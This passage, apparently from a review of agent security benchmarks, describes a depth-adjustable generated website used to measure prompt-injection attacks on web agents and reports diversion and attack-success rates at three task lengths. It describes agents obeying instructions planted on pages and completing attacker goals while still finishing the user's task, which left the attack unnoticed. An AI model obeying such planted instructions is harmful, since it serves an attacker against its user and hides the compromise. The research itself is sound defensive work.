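| WASP | About 7 actions | | The agent starts on the page with the attack |
| InjecAgent | 2–3 steps | | None |
| SecureWebArena | | 20 steps | Varies with the task |
| RedTeamCUA | | | Web and desktop |
| AdvSim2Real | 7.41 actions | 12 actions | Little or none |

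### Websites with a length setting

Liu and colleagues wanted to vary only the length of a task, since real tasks of different lengths also differ in difficulty. A language model wrote the pages of an imaginary travel website, and a program linked them into a tree with the home page at the top. The user's question concerns one page several levels below the home page. One question asks for the title of the page where hotel guests can request separate cooking utensils to avoid cross-contamination.

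The environment has six main rules, each of which removes a different source of confusion.

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The target is 6, 8 or 10 levels below the home page | Sets the minimum number of page changes |
| Each page has at most two links to lower pages, plus one back to the page above | Keeps the number of choices per page about the same at every depth |
| Only the target page contains the answer | Prevents the agent from answering correctly after reading half the route |
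| The agent may not edit addresses or use a search box | Prevents it from skipping levels |
| A single link joins the user's area to the restricted area | Makes it clear when the agent has left the area it needs |
| The agent can carry out the attacker's goal with clicks alone | Prevents an agent from looking safe because it can't fill in a complicated form |

The last rule addresses the problem with WASP. The attacker's goals come from WASP, but Liu and colleagues replaced the real GitLab and forum pages with simple menus. The agent still has to choose the right operations in the right order. The menus make the results a better measure of whether an agent obeys an attacker, but they probably raise the end-to-end rate above what the same agent would reach on the real sites.

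In a tree, every move in a wrong direction needs another move to undo it. If the target is $D$ levels down and the agent makes $w$ wrong moves, the number of page changes is

$$M = D + 2w$$

Suppose the target is six levels down, and the agent opens two wrong pages in a row before turning back. It makes 10 page changes and reads nine different pages: the home page, the six on the route and the two wrong ones. Without mistakes, it would make six page changes and read seven pages. The numbers of actions, page changes and new observations are therefore almost the same on this website, but they differ widely in AdvSim2Real.

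The two-link rule keeps each choice simple, but the site still grows quickly, with up to 64 pages at the sixth level and 1,024 at the tenth. An agent that picked links at random and never turned back would find a target at the tenth level about once in a thousand attempts. High completion rates therefore require labels that point clearly towards the target.

The ban on searching is the least realistic rule. Many people would use a search box to look for the cooking utensils and find the page in two or three actions. Liu and colleagues argue that the rule suits cases where the agent doesn't know where the information is and has to browse for it. The rule is also just a line in the user's instruction, so it works only if the agent obeys it.

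### What happened at three lengths

For each length, Liu and colleagues combined each of WASP's 12 GitLab goals with two user tasks, for a total of 24 samples. They ran each sample without an attack and with several published attacks. The table shows results for one of WASP's published attack templates, with one run per sample. The target model was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus.

| Measure | 6 levels | 8 levels | 10 levels |
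|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, no attack | 100% (24) | 91.67% (22) | 95.83% (23) |
| Agent diverted at some point | 50.00% (12) | 37.50% (9) | 91.67% (22) |
| Attacker's goal completed | 29.17% (7) | 25.00% (6) | 58.33% (14) |
| User's task completed despite the attack | 100% (24) | 66.67% (16) | 41.67% (10) |

Without an attack, results at the three lengths differ by one or two samples, so there is no sign that length alone made the tasks much harder. A moderate effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval at ten levels runs from about 80% to 99%.

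The attacker succeeded in seven samples at six levels, six at eight levels and 14 at ten levels. The drop is too small to matter, since one changed result would remove it. The rise is larger but still uncertain. A standard test gives $p = 0.04$ for the difference between eight and ten levels and $p = 0.08$ for six and ten. Making three comparisons increases the chance that one will look significant by luck. Each attacker goal also appears in two samples, so the 24 results aren't fully independent.

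The evidence is stronger for diversions, which rose from 12 samples at six levels to 22 at ten ($p = 0.003$). Once diverted, the agent completed the attacker's goal at similar rates (58%, 67% and 64%), so the extra successes at ten levels came from more frequent diversions. On the original WASP, even o1 completed only 19% of the attacker's goals after a diversion. The simpler menus probably account for much of the gap between that rate and the ones here, though the models also differ.

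A language model classified runs as diversions or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 94.0% of 200 steps, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 22.

The last row of the table shows a different pattern. At six levels, the agent completed every user's task, including in the seven runs where it also achieved the attacker's goal. Someone who checked only the user's result would have missed all seven attacks. At ten levels, the agent failed 14 of the user's tasks, so an attack would more often have been visible. These results are for one template, and some other published attacks disrupted the user's tasks most at eight levels.

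### How far the results carry

The pattern was similar with WASP's forum goals, but the attack worked less often. The same template succeeded in two of 18 samples at six levels, one at eight and three at ten. At ten levels, it diverted the agent in 38.89% of the samples with forum goals and 91.67% of those with GitLab goals. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by contrast, attacks diverted agents more often on the forum than on GitLab. The two studies used different models and attacks, and in the adjustable environment the user's task takes place on a travel website for both forum and GitLab goals. A success rate for GitLab attacks in one environment therefore can't be applied to another.

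Liu and colleagues also built a version with folders and files, where the target is ten levels down and the attacker's goals come from InjecAgent. The agent completed 95% of the 20 tasks without an attack. Two attack templates from InjecAgent never achieved the attacker's goal, but they reduced task completion to 20% and 30%, a drop that the attack success rate does not measure. The judge found diversions in only three and two of the runs, so most of the failures were neither successful attacks nor recognised diversions. The agent may have stopped early or lost its way after reading the planted text.

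Each published attack enters at a single page, the one that users' tasks visit most often, whatever the length of the task. A longer task lengthens the route after that page, and perhaps the route to the restricted area, but adds no planted instructions. The results therefore don't test whether risk adds up as an agent reads more untrusted pages. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of pages an attacker can write on as well as the depth.

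It is also unclear why ten levels differed from six and eight. The model might become easier to divert when it has a longer history or expects a longer search. But each depth uses different target pages and questions, so the difference could also come from the pages at ten levels. Liu and colleagues' own attack had the highest end-to-end rate at all three lengths, but that doesn't explain why the published attacks had different results at ten levels. Testing several separately generated websites at each depth would help distinguish an effect of length from a peculiarity of one site.

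Researchers would also need about 42 independent samples at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 29% and 58%, and about 160 if the difference were half as large. WASP has only 12 GitLab goals, so most of these samples would have to come from new user tasks, new attacker goals or new websites.

Even with more samples, the generated pages would still be much simpler than real ones. They have a title, some text and a few links, while a real travel site also has menus, adverts, filters and reviews from many people. Liu and colleagues kept the pages simple so that length would be the main thing that changed. A result that held up across several models would still need testing on ordinary websites, where an agent can search, skip levels and get lost in more ways.
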